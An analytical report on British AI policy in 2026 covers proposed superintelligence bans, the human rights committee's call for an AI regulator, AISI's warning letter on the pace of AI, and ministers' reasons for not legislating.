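In 2026 some parliamentarians went further and sought to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI that would far exceed human abilities and might escape human control. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills to ban it in both Britain and the United States. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

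Seventy parliamentarians are about 5% of the two houses combined, and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help. Still, in 2021 an MP had asked a government adviser what AI was, and five years later dozens of parliamentarians were willing to publicly support a ban on a form of it that did not exist.

Narayan replied at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

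John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can legally train a model on its own material or on material it has a licence to use. One that copies without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban. Breese also describes Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

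That points to a larger problem with Narayan's argument. Supporters of a ban mostly fear a system built by an American or Chinese company, and a shortage of British data centres does not protect them from it. Sobel's bill would not protect them by itself either, and the minister would have had a stronger case if he had argued that.

He made a better one on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London. Narayan cited the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that new laws are not enough and that a state needs institutions "with deep expertise to act". He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

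This is the best official defence of setting up AISI before passing a law, and the Tony Blair Institute had been making a similar argument since 2023. But the Factory Act of 1833 both created the four inspectors and gave them the right to enter mills. Without that right, they would have had to wait for owners to invite them in and would have protected very few children. AISI has at least 25 times as many experts but no equivalent right of entry.

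### The human rights committee and the overdue reply

On 14 September 2026, the day before Stan reported the parliamentarians' letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions about a different set of dangers. The committee, drawn from both houses, had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, including the one with regulators in February.

They described AI that creates sexual images of women and girls, profiles prisoners in ways that particularly affect Black and minority ethnic people, scans faces in public without consent, and singles out workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and said no single body coordinated the regulators.

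The committee wanted the government to:

- introduce a dedicated AI bill
- create a new AI regulator
- ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to their risk
- impose strong sanctions on organisations whose AI damages human rights
- place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, so that developers cannot simply pass their liability on to customers.

This goes further than the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 proposals to strengthen existing regulators and try out an ombudsman. Three more years of slow progress by those regulators had made a new one easier to justify. The proposal on liability resembles what BT had told the Lords, so it has support in business as well as among campaigners. Unlike the committee, ministers would have to cost a regulator and decide which other public spending should pay for it.

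The government had until 14 November, two months after the report, to respond. It had still not replied on 1 December, when the campaign group Open Rights Group published an open letter to Burnham, the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In it, ten people, most of them heads of campaign groups and charities, complained that the government's approach "systematically overlooks the human rights implications of AI technologies".

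They asked for a bill that would place duties on everyone who develops or uses AI, prohibit systems incompatible with human rights, and create an independent regulator with real power. They also wanted Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. Finally, they wanted the law to contain no exemptions that would weaken people's rights, a demand that would be hard to reconcile with the secrecy that police and intelligence agencies expect.

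None of the four organisations signed the letter. One signatory, the Cambridge professor Gina Neff, had contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's joint paper in 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees with much of the letter, and its absence need not indicate disagreement, since research institutes often stay out of campaigns whose aims they support.

### An answer within a day

Another letter, sent to Burnham on 29 November, got a much faster response. In it, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote about the pace of AI development. De Zoete was the adviser who had helped bring the companies' warnings to Sunak's Downing Street. *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’* (Self, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques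 would be adequate for much more capable systems. De Zoete and Burnikell thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, although they called this highly uncertain.

The next day, Burnham read part of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. The prime minister called AISI "a global asset" and gave Sunak the credit for it, according to the transcript published by the MP who questioned him (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

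The contrast with the human rights committee is not quite a fair test, because ministers can publish a letter from their own scientists in an afternoon, whereas a formal reply to a committee needs agreement between departments and is often late. Still, AISI could write directly to the prime minister and expect him to read it. People working on discrimination by AI had no equivalent institution inside government. Having one may be the most lasting advantage the frontier-risk frame gained in 2023.

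Burnham proposed four international "guardrails". People should be able to control AI and tell when it is going wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should check that developers are managing those risks. Finally, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, and would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

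Burnham's international plan did not match the domestic one. Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps in Britain's own arrangements, and several of them correspond closely to what he wanted other countries to accept.

| Burnham's proposal to the G20 | Gap that the MPs had found in Britain |
|---|---|
| People can step in when AI goes wrong | No power to restrict or halt a model's use |
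| Developers report incidents quickly | No compulsory incident reporting |
| Independent experts check developers' work | No statutory access to models and no independent verification of safety claims |
| AI stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | Too few safeguards before a company releases a model that it cannot recall |

The MPs wanted legislation to close these gaps, as well as better redress and a framework of digital rights, so they drew on both the frontier-risk and the social-harm frames. Their chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that his principles echoed their report. Burnham welcomed the question but promised no AI bill.

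Burnham did promise a cyber security bill. In late November attackers had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and the government had taken some services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

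The usual distinction between frontier risk and present harm would have meant very little to a claimant who could not reach the benefits office that week. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services such as water to report a serious attack within 24 hours. It did not cover government services, and ministers offered only to review whether to include them. It also did not require AI developers to report that one of their models had helped the attackers.

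### Access as a reason not to legislate

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained on the BBC why the government would not legislate to slow down frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him saying that losing access "would be counterproductive". Reynolds said that companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and, after a delay, in China.

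The threat is real for a country of Britain's size. A company could decide that a market of about 70 million people did not justify complying with a difficult law, and AISI would then lose its early access to new models just when its directors were most worried about them. The Tony Blair Institute's group had made a milder version of this argument in 2024.

But AISI itself identified a problem with waiting. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Parliament usually takes many months to pass a bill and longer to bring it into force, so if ministers wait until the need is obvious, they may finish too late. The Trump administration's hostility to international guardrails also makes it risky to rely on a compact in November 2027.

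Reynolds's argument is strongest against a ban or a compulsory slowdown, which the BBC had asked him about. It is weaker against a duty to report incidents or a power to demand information in an emergency, because these would cost a company much less than leaving the British market. It also applies to only part of what the human rights committee wants. An American developer might object to paying for faults in its model, but it is unlikely to withdraw the model because a British employer has to explain an automated decision to cut a warehouse worker's shifts.
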